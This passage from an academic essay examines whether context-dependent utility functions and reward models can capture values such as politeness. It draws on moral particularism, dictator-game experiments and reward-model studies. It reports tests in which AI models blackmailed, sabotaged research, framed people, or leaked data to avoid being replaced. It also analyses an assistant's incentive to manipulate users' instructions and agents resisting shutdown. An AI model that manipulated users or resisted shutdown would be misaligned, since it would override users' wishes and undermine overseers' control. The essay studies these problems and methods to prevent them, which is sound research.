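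Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how descriptive information changes moral verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life and judge the act right, until we find out that it also cost many more lives. Tsu sets out their main argument in order to resist it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012). People learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that learners have picked up a pattern the cases share, and that nobody could have learned the word without one.

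The pattern may be complicated. Wittgenstein thought games have no feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are just four games. The first and second share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that all four have the property "F1 or F2 or F3". This threatens to make their claim trivial, because the four games also share the property of being the first, second, third or fourth game, which nobody would deny. Tsu defends them on this point because a disjunction of features, unlike a list of games, can extend to a fifth game.

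Tsu is more persuaded by an objection from Jay Garfield about learning. If the pattern is short and clear, it is puzzling that nobody has stated it, even for games. If it is enormously complex, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people with limited memories learn it. They can answer that people often learn patterns they can't state, and speakers do follow rules of grammar they couldn't formulate. But even if that is right, a modeler still can't write the pattern down.

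Neither side denies that some function from neutral facts to moral verdicts exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports wide agreement that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If so, a complete neutral description of an act and its circumstances determines whether the act is polite, and u(x, c) can record the verdict. But this function may be no better than a lookup table. The entry also reports general agreement that it isn't a moral principle, because it would be a huge disjunction, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing.

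The disagreement is about whether a more useful function exists. If McDowell is right, a utility function over neutral features can fit every past verdict about politeness, but no one could use those features alone to judge new cases. The modeler would need evaluative features, such as whether an act shows respect, and someone who understands the value would have to judge whether they are present in each new context. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, there is a neutral pattern simple enough for a human brain to learn, and a learning system with enough examples might find it too. But the modeler can't learn from their argument which features to list.

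The fact that people learn what politeness is doesn't show that a machine could learn it from neutral features alone. A child who learns the word can already feel slighted and can tell when she has upset someone, and she can use these reactions to sort new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that her reactions also depend on neutral facts, so her verdict is still a function of those facts. That seems right, but the function then includes a model of human reactions. Polite acts could therefore follow a pattern, as they say, even if an outsider without those reactions would see no similarity among them.

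Intermediate views also help a modeler. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyze a courageous act, roughly, as one in which someone accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and which is good for that reason. The encyclopedia's article on thick concepts presents this as a way to separate description from evaluation while accepting that an outsider would misapply the concept. The description limits the concept to acts that risk harm, but applying it also requires deciding which goals are good and how good they are. A utility function for courage would therefore need another utility function inside it to value those goals. A stuntman and a firefighter may run the same risk, so judging whether either is courageous requires comparing what each is trying to achieve with what could go wrong.

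In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen doubts that gaps in a thick term's description show that evaluation must fill them, because he argues that the gaps would arise even if evaluation were no part of the term's meaning. He also mentions Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who despises justice but clearly means to discuss the same thing as its admirers. If facts about the context can fill the gaps, a learner may need a better description of the context more than it needs to share anyone's outlook.

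Even a good list of features may not have stable weights. Many philosophers who doubt that morality consists of principles hold that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The humor of a remark may be a reason to make it at a party, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and neither during a fire drill. A utility function can represent this by giving "funny" a different weight for each occasion. But if the modeler has seen only parties and funerals, the function has no weight for a job interview unless something connects it with those occasions.

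### Procedures in place of features

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend treating values such as helpfulness as features of a utility function, but don't think it is enough, partly because values take so much work to apply. To judge whether an act is universalizable, for example, a person has to simulate what would happen if everyone did it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide:

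- *Evaluate*: a separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options.
- *Commensurate*: another procedure combines the results in a way that may depend on the context, and leaves some options unranked if it can't compare them.
- *Decide*: a third procedure chooses an action on the basis of the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

The model is meant to describe how people decide, not to serve as a design for AI systems. It doesn't require people to go through all three stages every time, since habit can store the results of earlier evaluations.

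A procedure can give the right answer in new cases where a fixed property gives the wrong one. Suppose Pauline's host brings more apples whenever the basket runs out. The last apple in the basket still lacks Dietrich and List's property "polite", so their model predicts that she will avoid it. If she instead follows a procedure of checking whether taking the apple would stop everyone else from having one, she will find nothing wrong with taking it. If no more fruit is coming and the other guests would like some of each kind, the property and the procedure give the same answer for all 262,143 baskets, so watching Pauline choose from every one wouldn't reveal which she follows.

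Universalizing works in a similar way. A guest at a table of six wonders whether she may take two apples from a bowl of ten. If everyone took two, they would need twelve, so she takes one. From a bowl of fourteen she could take two. The procedure works for any number of guests and apples, and she can use it to work out which facts she needs to find out at a new table.

All of this can be written inside u(x, c). Let e₁ to eₙ be the scores from the evaluation procedures, and let g be the procedure that combines them:

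u(x, c) = g(e₁(x, c), …, eₙ(x, c), c)

For the guest deciding whether to take a second apple, u can be 0 for taking one, 1 for taking two if there are at least twice as many apples as guests, and −1 for taking two otherwise. If g can't compare some of the options, the modeler needs a set of utility functions, as she did for Sartre's student. With that exception, a utility function can include any procedure whose result is a number, but the prediction then comes from the procedure.

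Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide also needs limits on its procedures, just as the hospital's rulebook needed a limit on its checklists. If an evaluation procedure can look up a stored verdict for each context, the three stages can fit any set of choices.

### Links between values

Edelman and colleagues want to record how values support one another, partly so that AI systems can apply them in situations nobody foresaw. One early method, moral graph elicitation, asks people what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Edelman and colleagues also describe how a third value can settle a conflict between two others. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may explain when each should take priority.

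Suppose a friend asks how his speech went, and it went badly. If he is giving it again tomorrow, telling him is more respectful, because he can still improve it. If it was his only speech and he is about to go to bed, tact may be more respectful. A utility function with separate weights for honesty and tact could represent both verdicts but would need new weights for the next case. A function that scores each answer by how much respect it shows might handle the next case without new weights. Both functions have the form u(x, c), so any advantage the second has in new cases comes from its link to respect.

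The link between tact and respect helps only if the system can tell what respect requires, and respect is a thick concept too. McDowell's outsider, who can't tell which remarks are tactful, gains little from learning that tact is a form of respect. Links between values can narrow how a value extends to new cases, but the system must already be able to apply some of the concepts they connect.

Language models might supply that ability, but Edelman and colleagues warn against giving them only words to go by. In their example, an AI system is instructed to "be helpful to users," and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might decide to provide them so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction fits all three options. Adding to the instruction that help matters to students because it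 enables them to learn would rule out the first, but the system would still have to judge which of the other two would teach this student more.

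## Experiments on learning context-dependent values

People can often tell what a norm requires in an unfamiliar situation, even if they can't list the features they go by. A modeler can use these judgments to build a context-conditioned utility function and then test its predictions. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked one group of people how appropriate various acts were, then used the answers to predict what another group would do.

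### Measuring the norm before the choice

They studied the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with an anonymous partner. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the partner with nothing. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, so a utility function over final amounts of money has to predict the same choices in both.

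The 199 raters came from participant pools at two universities in Pittsburgh and one in Michigan. Each read about one version and rated every possible act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A rater earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if her rating of a randomly chosen act matched the most common rating in her session. She therefore had a reason to report what she thought others would call appropriate, whatever she thought herself. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and averaged them:

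| Dictator's and partner's final amounts | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it, even when the partner ended up with the same amount. The utility function adds this judgment to the money:

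u(a, c) = β × (dictator's money) + γ × N(a, c)

Here N(a, c) is the average rating of act a in version c, and β and γ are the weights on money and on appropriateness. The ratings imply two predictions for any positive weights. More dictators should split equally in the bully version, because every greedier act is rated further below the equal split there. A larger share of those who keep more than half should take everything, because the ratings of the intermediate acts drop more than the rating of the greediest one.

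Another 106 people then played as dictators for real money. Leaving out the nine who gave away more than half, 8 of 48 (17%) split equally in the standard version and 18 of 49 (37%) in the bully version. Of those who left the partner less than $5, 16 of 40 (40%) left nothing in the standard version and 16 of 31 (52%) in the bully version. The evidence for the second prediction is weak. The difference is significant in Krupka and Weber's regression, but in a simple comparison of the two proportions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

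They estimated β at 0.656 per dollar and γ at 1.858, so dictators behaved as if they would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. In the standard version, keeping everything has a utility of 5.07 and splitting equally has a utility of 4.90. In the bully version, the utilities are 4.89 and 5.01, so the ranking reverses even though the weights stay the same. Their model also turns differences in utility into odds. In the standard version, it predicts 1.2 people keeping everything for each person splitting equally, while the actual ratio was 2. In the bully version, the predicted and actual ratios were both 0.89.

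The function is testable because the ratings came from people other than the dictators, so the modeler didn't derive N from the choices the function is meant to explain. A lookup table for these two games needs 20 free numbers, one for each of the eleven acts in each version, minus one per version because the zero point is arbitrary, whereas Krupka and Weber fitted only two. If raters had seen no difference between giving and taking, the function would have wrongly predicted the same choices in both versions.

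A harder test is whether the weights predict behavior in other experiments. The raters also judged acts from earlier studies, including one in which dictators could take $10 and leave without the partner learning about the game. Raters gave this exit −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping everything. Using the weights from their own dictators, Krupka and Weber predicted the main features of the shift toward leaving. But the same weights predicted too much fairness in an experiment with $5 at stake and an option to take $1 from the partner. Dictators there seemed willing to pay only $2.67 for appropriateness. The difference in weights between the experiments wasn't statistically significant, but the $5 experiment had only 70 dictators, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

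Over 80% of raters called the equal split very appropriate in each version, though most dictators didn't choose it, which suggests that the raters weren't just guessing what most people do. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) also found that the method gives similar ratings whether the respondents are dictators, recipients or people with no stake in the game.

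These results support the defender of utility functions. A function that includes a contextual norm made predictions that could have failed, and most were correct, though only for small sums in one simple kind of game. The results don't show that the function can extend the norm to new games. The weights carry over from one game to the next, but N is still a lookup table filled in from a survey, in which people read a description of each new game and said what was appropriate.

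### Reward models that read the context

Surveying people about every new situation is impractical, so chatbot developers need a system that can infer what a context requires. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, usually a language model trained on people's comparisons of responses to score each one. Most reward models apply a single standard to everyone. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that also takes a description of the context as input, which makes its score a context-conditioned utility.

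The dataset gives each request two possible responses and two contexts, with a different response better in each context. For example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response discusses vitamins and the history of the dish if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. A model that ignores the context gets exactly half of such cases right, so it can only score higher by using the context. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote the data, and people agreed with at least 95% of its labels in a small check.

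The table shows how often the reward model chose the right response, before and after training on these reversals. Another research group collected the contexts in the last row, which are instructions to a chatbot.

| Kind of context | No context given | Context given, before training | Context given, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| A description of the situation | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
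| Instructions from another dataset | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |

The first two rows test new requests but not new kinds of context, because the same procedure produced the training and test data. The last row is better evidence of generalization. Training helped there too, but the model still got about a fifth of the cases wrong.

The model trained by Pitis and colleagues did worse when the context favored the opposite of what people normally want. They told several models to give poor responses higher ratings, which should have reversed most of the models' judgments. On a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, their trained model still matched people's original preferences 51.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

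They also prove a bound on the error of a model that first guesses the context and then scores the responses:

total error ≤ error in scoring given the true context + change in the scores from guessing the wrong context

A more detailed context makes scoring easier but makes the context harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context is "The preferred response is", followed by that response. Scoring is then trivial because whoever wrote the context has already made the judgment. This repeats the problem with the lookup table, except that the verdict is now in the description of the situation. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the context doesn't give away the answer, and a criterion that requires "verified nutritional facts" nearly gives it away. When the context was a general profile of the user, which had to serve for every request, accuracy was only 80.3%.

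In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a model on criteria it had not seen in training. They wrote 200 principles for judging text, such as favoring clear language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. The model ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time under the new principles, up from 71.3% before training. A version trained and tested without the principles scored 67.4%, so the model was using them.

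This is the best evidence among these reward models that a scoring function can apply a standard it wasn't trained on. But the principles concern the content, logic, structure, style and tone of a text, and most are easier to apply than honesty or respect. Four language models supplied the correct test answers by consensus, and two people checked each one. The training answers came from a similar consensus without the human check, so the reward model may have learned partly how those four models apply a principle.

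Someone still has to choose the principle. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that language models barely improved as judges when they wrote their own principles, but improved when researchers gave them a filtered set. On two benchmarks, accuracy was 1.5 to 4 percentage points higher with the filtered principles than with the self-written ones.

Other reward models infer the standard from examples of a person's past choices that a developer places in the input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models learn what the person prefers. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, so the examples described someone with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

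On one dataset, including the examples raised the models' accuracy on the training data from about 49% to at least 97%, so the models were using them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked before. A model could in effect identify the user without learning anything about her values. This supports the rejoinder, because a score that depends on context can fit the training data almost perfectly and yet barely change when the preferences reverse.

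*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), however, describes a reward model that follows reversed examples with up to 89% accuracy, even when they favor harmful or dishonest responses. A reversal of a single standard, such as harmlessness, is probably easier to detect than a reversal of one person's mixed tastes, so the two results may be compatible.

Examples may also contain too little information. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), small models given only a person's choices couldn't adapt to preferences unlike those in their training. They could adapt when the data also included how long each choice took. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, but the choice alone doesn't show how strong the preference is.

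### A graph of values

Moral graph elicitation starts by asking people what they care about, whereas the reward models above start from criteria or choices. It is the most developed attempt to collect values in the detailed form that critics of utility functions want. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which criticizes preference models.

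Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If the participant replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices she had made and what she had paid attention to. The interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. One person's card for honesty might list doubts about the evidence, while another's might list ways a listener could misunderstand.

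GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labeled with the context. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A value scores high if many arrows lead to it, especially from values that score high themselves.

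About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. These ratings are evidence that people recognize their values in this form, but they don't show whether a system using the graph would act as those people think it should.

The study includes one check on new cases. Participants saw a mix of values that people had given for the participant's own question and for the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the values from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalize, but values vague enough to suit any question could produce the same result. The procedure also favored values similar to the participant's own, regardless of which question they came from, and this could have evened out the two rates. Nobody applied a value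 to a new case and compared the verdict with what the value's holder would say.

The 100 arrows also leave nearly all pairs of values uncompared, since 85 values form 3,570 pairs even in a single context. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing people stories written to favor the reverse change would help measure this effect.

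The study therefore doesn't settle whether detailed values generalize better than a utility function. It left training a model on the graph to later work.

### Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Two studies from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compare training on good behavior with training on the reasons behind it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents said the preferred cheeses were liked because they were affordable, and the other's said it was because they were American. Both copies then trained on the same examples of these preferences.

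The copies then generalized differently. The first more often preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. The copies resemble Nora and Mia, who condemned the same lies for different reasons and disagreed about new lies.

This strongly supports the rejoinder, because both copies had learned the same verdicts, and only the stated reasons could account for the difference. The documents described the broader values directly, so each copy might have learned its value from the documents alone, but copies that saw only the documents generalized less well than those that also saw the cheese examples. As with Nora and Mia, a utility function could represent either value, but the cheese preferences don't determine which one a copy learned.

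Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied more serious behavior. They put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%.

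Changing the explanations in the examples gave much better results. The responses were generated with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly, which was removed before training. The AI system in these examples still declined to misbehave, but it was more likely to discuss its values. Training on them reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 3%. The comparison gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

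In a third dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude gave thoughtful answers in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. None of the examples showed an AI system facing temptation. Training on this dataset matched the best results from the others with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also showed the least misaligned behavior overall in a broader automated assessment. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of 1%.

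These results suggest that examples with reasons generalize better than examples without them. The results don't completely isolate the effect of the reasons, since an answer rewritten to fit the constitution may also be better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested only their own company's models.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Alibaba models. In their test, a model could do harm, for instance by leaking company data, to avoid being replaced. Training on documents about the principles and then on ordinary conversations reduced the misbehavior rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rate at 48% and 14%. But the documents' advantage shrank as the number of conversations grew.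 With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, the second model's misbehavior rate came close to zero without the documents.

Another of their experiments gives the defender some support. They wrote three documents based on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one split them into many more specific rules. The last two were equally long, and both led to better behavior in new situations than the bare rules did. So more specific rules can help a system generalize even without an explanation of the reasons for them.

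Explanations did work better against one kind of error, in which a model distorted its safety rules to justify doing harm. The first model made this error 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. The second model's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

### Reasons that end up in a score

Several of these findings don't favor either side, because the developers used the reasons to produce a number. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained Claude to imitate written responses, but report similar effects from using the same situations in reinforcement learning. The benefits of training on documents about the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning. A critic can credit the reasons with the improvement, and a defender can reply that a reward function was compatible with those reasons and may have helped.

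The moral graph would raise the same problem if someone trained a system on it. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest finding the best value for each context, rating responses by how well they follow it, and training on the ratings. If the system behaved well, the interviews and the ratings would both have contributed.

Yu and colleagues trained a chatbot this way, using 2,000 requests and a single written principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. Their reward model scored the responses, and the chatbot learned from the scores. It refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and still refused most harmful ones. This shows that scores can teach a chatbot a written principle, but not that they could have replaced the principle.

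Another of their results bears more directly on the dispute. Their reward model normally writes out its reasoning before it scores the responses. When they turned this off, its accuracy under new principles fell from 81.9% to 73.9%, although it still received the same principles. The written reasoning therefore seems to contribute something that the model can't supply when it scores directly. But the model had learned to score with its reasoning written out, so part of the drop may come from removing a step it relied on. A fairer comparison would train a second model from the start to score without reasoning, on the same principles and examples.

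## Giving the utility function to a system that maximizes it

Arbitrary numbers in a utility function are harmless when the function only describes choices, but they can matter once a system maximizes it. In the hospital's privacy software, for example, withholding information has utility 0 and permitted sharing has positive utility. If the software maximizes total utility over a year, it scores higher the more often the norm permits sharing, so it has an incentive to nag patients into signing consent forms. If the modeler instead gives the right act 0 and the wrong act −1 in every context, the verdicts stay the same, but extra consent forms no longer raise the total.

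### Rewards added across contexts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar argument about AI assistants. A designer might give an assistant a reward R(s, c) that depends on the state of the world s and on the context c, such as the user's current instructions. The designer hopes that the user will set the context and the assistant will do whatever it calls for. But an assistant that keeps working from one context to the next maximizes the total

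U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

and it can raise this total by spending more steps in contexts that pay well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. The assistant might, for example, persuade the user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a student asks an assistant to help her work out an essay herself (context A), and the assistant receives a utility of 0.6 per step. If she asked it to write the essay for her (context B), it would receive 0.9 per step. The assistant has ten steps left and could use the first, which gives it no utility, to persuade her to switch.

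| | Stay in A | Persuade her to switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 |
| With 0.3 subtracted from every reward in B | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |

Persuasion increases the assistant's reward under the original function but not after the subtraction. The subtraction only shifts B's zero point, which is arbitrary, so it changes no choice within either context. Any record of choices made within A and within B therefore fits both reward functions equally well, and can't be used to predict whether an assistant that maximizes the fitted function will manipulate the student. A reward model that learns only from comparisons between responses in the same context has the same limitation.

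### Preferences only within a schedule of contexts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues blame the incentive on completeness, meaning that the total ranks every possible future against every other, including futures in which the user gives different instructions. They propose removing some of these comparisons. A schedule specifies which context holds at each time, such as A for all ten steps, or A for one step and then B for nine. The assistant would have complete preferences among futures with the same schedule and no preference between futures with different schedules.

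The idea comes from work on AI systems that might resist being turned off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they are shut down after the same length of time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard shutdown as a special case of their problem, since it moves a system into a context that never yields any utility. Thornley agrees that the condition could be extended to other contexts.

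By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random. This sounds alarming, because an assistant that chose at random between persuading the student and leaving her alone would often persuade her. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain which future its act will produce. The student might switch without any prompting, and persuasion might fail, so both schedules are possible whatever the assistant does. It can then compare its acts one schedule at a time. Suppose the chance that she switches after the first step is 5% if the assistant helps with the essay and 95% if it tries to persuade her:

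| | Total if she stays in A | Total if she switches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the essay | 6.0 | 0.6 + 8.1 = 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Try to persuade her | 5.4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

An expected utility maximizer uses the last column to decide, so it tries to persuade her. Thornley's agent uses the other two columns, in which helping is better whatever she does. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop customer who is happy to let a wheel pick her flavor, and so won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this principle and the missing preferences, Thornley proves that the agent never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

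The zero point of each context's reward scale no longer matters, because raising every reward in B by a constant adds the same amount to both entries in a column. The units still matter, because on a schedule that includes both contexts the assistant may have to trade good work in A against good work in B.

The protection also depends on manipulation using up resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always does this, but influencing a user may take fewer resources. An assistant has to word its answer somehow, and wording that makes the student more likely to ask for a finished essay may be just as helpful for the current step as wording that doesn't. If so, the two tie in every column, and the assistant has no reason to avoid the manipulative wording.

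The designer must also decide what counts as a context. If the context includes whether the student is satisfied, futures in which she is satisfied have different schedules from those in which she isn't, so the assistant has no preference between them. If every history is its own context, the assistant has no preferences.

Even with sensible contexts, an agent that disregards its influence on the schedule can behave recklessly. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterward, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the agent steals because theft yields a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

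Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the performance lost in this way has no upper limit, since the agent won't favor a longer life however much good it could do with the extra time. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he is jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that this reasoning fails only for people who care which outcome they get, whereas the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't show that the agent would be useful. For example, an assistant set to give brief answers should sometimes suggest a more careful mode, such as when the question is about a drug overdose. If making the suggestion takes any effort, an assistant with no preference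 between schedules won't make it unless the designer rewards the suggestion itself.

### Training the missing preferences

Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. An agent attempts the same small task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and its reward for collecting a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, m is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ is a constant below 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first attempt's length on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and choosing the other length multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent does best by varying the length, but it can't remember which length is due, so it learns to choose at random. Dividing by m makes the best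 performance at each length worth the same.

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, showed that the method works for very simple agents on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. Ordinary agents almost always chose the same length on a given grid. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75 on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths. They collected 74% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents.

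A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applied the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models trained on choices with guaranteed results and were tested on choices with uncertain ones. In one test question, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can change these chances to 30% and 70% by giving up one point in either case. That raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, but an agent with the intended preferences would refuse. Training reduced the average probability of making such a trade from 62% to 30% in Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score whether shutdown came early or late, so it may have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown in general.

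These results are promising for shutdown, but none of the experiments tested switching between contexts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that the training method may not apply to it. A developer can easily measure how long a system ran, but it is harder to tell whether a student who asks for "just the introduction" has changed her instructions. There are also many more schedules to consider than lengths. A task of up to ten steps has ten possible lengths, but if each step is in context A or B and the first is in A, ten steps have 512 possible schedules. The reward formula would need at least a rough estimate of the best possible performance on each one.

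### Balancing utilities across contexts

A defender of utility functions can keep complete preferences and balance the contexts by choosing where to set each one's zero, as subtracting 0.3 did for the student's assistant. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives adults wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. At the door, it loses 1 if it checks someone's ID or if a human doing a spot check finds that it made a mistake, but humans check only 1% of guests. The robot maximizes its total by giving everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

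Subtracting 1 from the utility of both serving and refusing guests with wristbands at the bar would remove this incentive. Serving them would be worth 0 and refusing them −1, so the robot would still serve the same people, but it would no longer gain anything from wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead make the reward at the bar depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

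The balance must be more exact the further ahead the system plans. With ten steps left, the assistant gains by persuading the student to switch if its reward in B is more than about 0.67 a step. If the reward is less than 0.54 and she is about to switch on her own, it gains by spending an unrewarded step to stop her. Between these values, it gains from neither. With 1,000 steps left, the reward must be between 0.5994 and 0.6006. The balance also shifts as the assistant improves. If it got better at writing essays and its reward in B rose by 0.3 a step, persuasion would again yield 8.1.

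The designer could have the system calculate the correction from its own expectations. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version, in which a system that reaches a shutdown button receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. The system may still avoid places that have buttons. Similarly, an assistant that is indifferent to the student's answer might still avoid asking whether she is happy with her instructions. Thornley adds that agents balanced by Armstrong's method act as if shutdown were impossible, so they have no incentive to keep the button working.

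### Uncertainty about the utility function

The designer could also leave the assistant unsure which utility function is right, but uncertainty alone doesn't remove the incentive to persuade the student. If the assistant gives equal weight to the two reward functions for her essay, it expects (8.1 + 5.4)/2 = 6.75 from persuading her and 6.0 from staying in A. Leaving the choice to her is better than persuading her if she knows which function is right and will choose accordingly. She then switches at once for a total of 9.0 if the original rewards are right, and otherwise stays in A for 6.0, so the assistant expects 7.5.

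Thorstad uses the same idea against the claim that advanced systems would resist shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad, so a system that cares about what people want has a reason to comply. An instruction that the assistant talked the student into is much weaker evidence of what she wants.

This defense works only if she knows what is good for her, the assistant recognizes that she does, and her preferences stay the same. If persuasion changes her preference to a finished essay, her new instruction is accurate evidence of that new preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for such changes, all of which either tend to cause unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. Uncertainty and missing preferences can be combined, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,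 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for using both.

### Working in one context at a time

A system that stops when its context ends has nothing to gain from a later context with higher rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-dependent rewards may be good enough for systems with such limits, and they think most AI systems at the time of writing were tools of this kind. These limits would rule out an assistant that plans across many tasks, which many AI companies want to build.

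A short planning horizon is a weaker limit. Over T steps, persuading the student gives more total utility only if 0.9 × (T − 1) is greater than 0.6 × T, so an assistant that plans three steps ahead or fewer has no incentive to do it. But if B gave 1.5 per step, planning two steps ahead would be enough to create the incentive.

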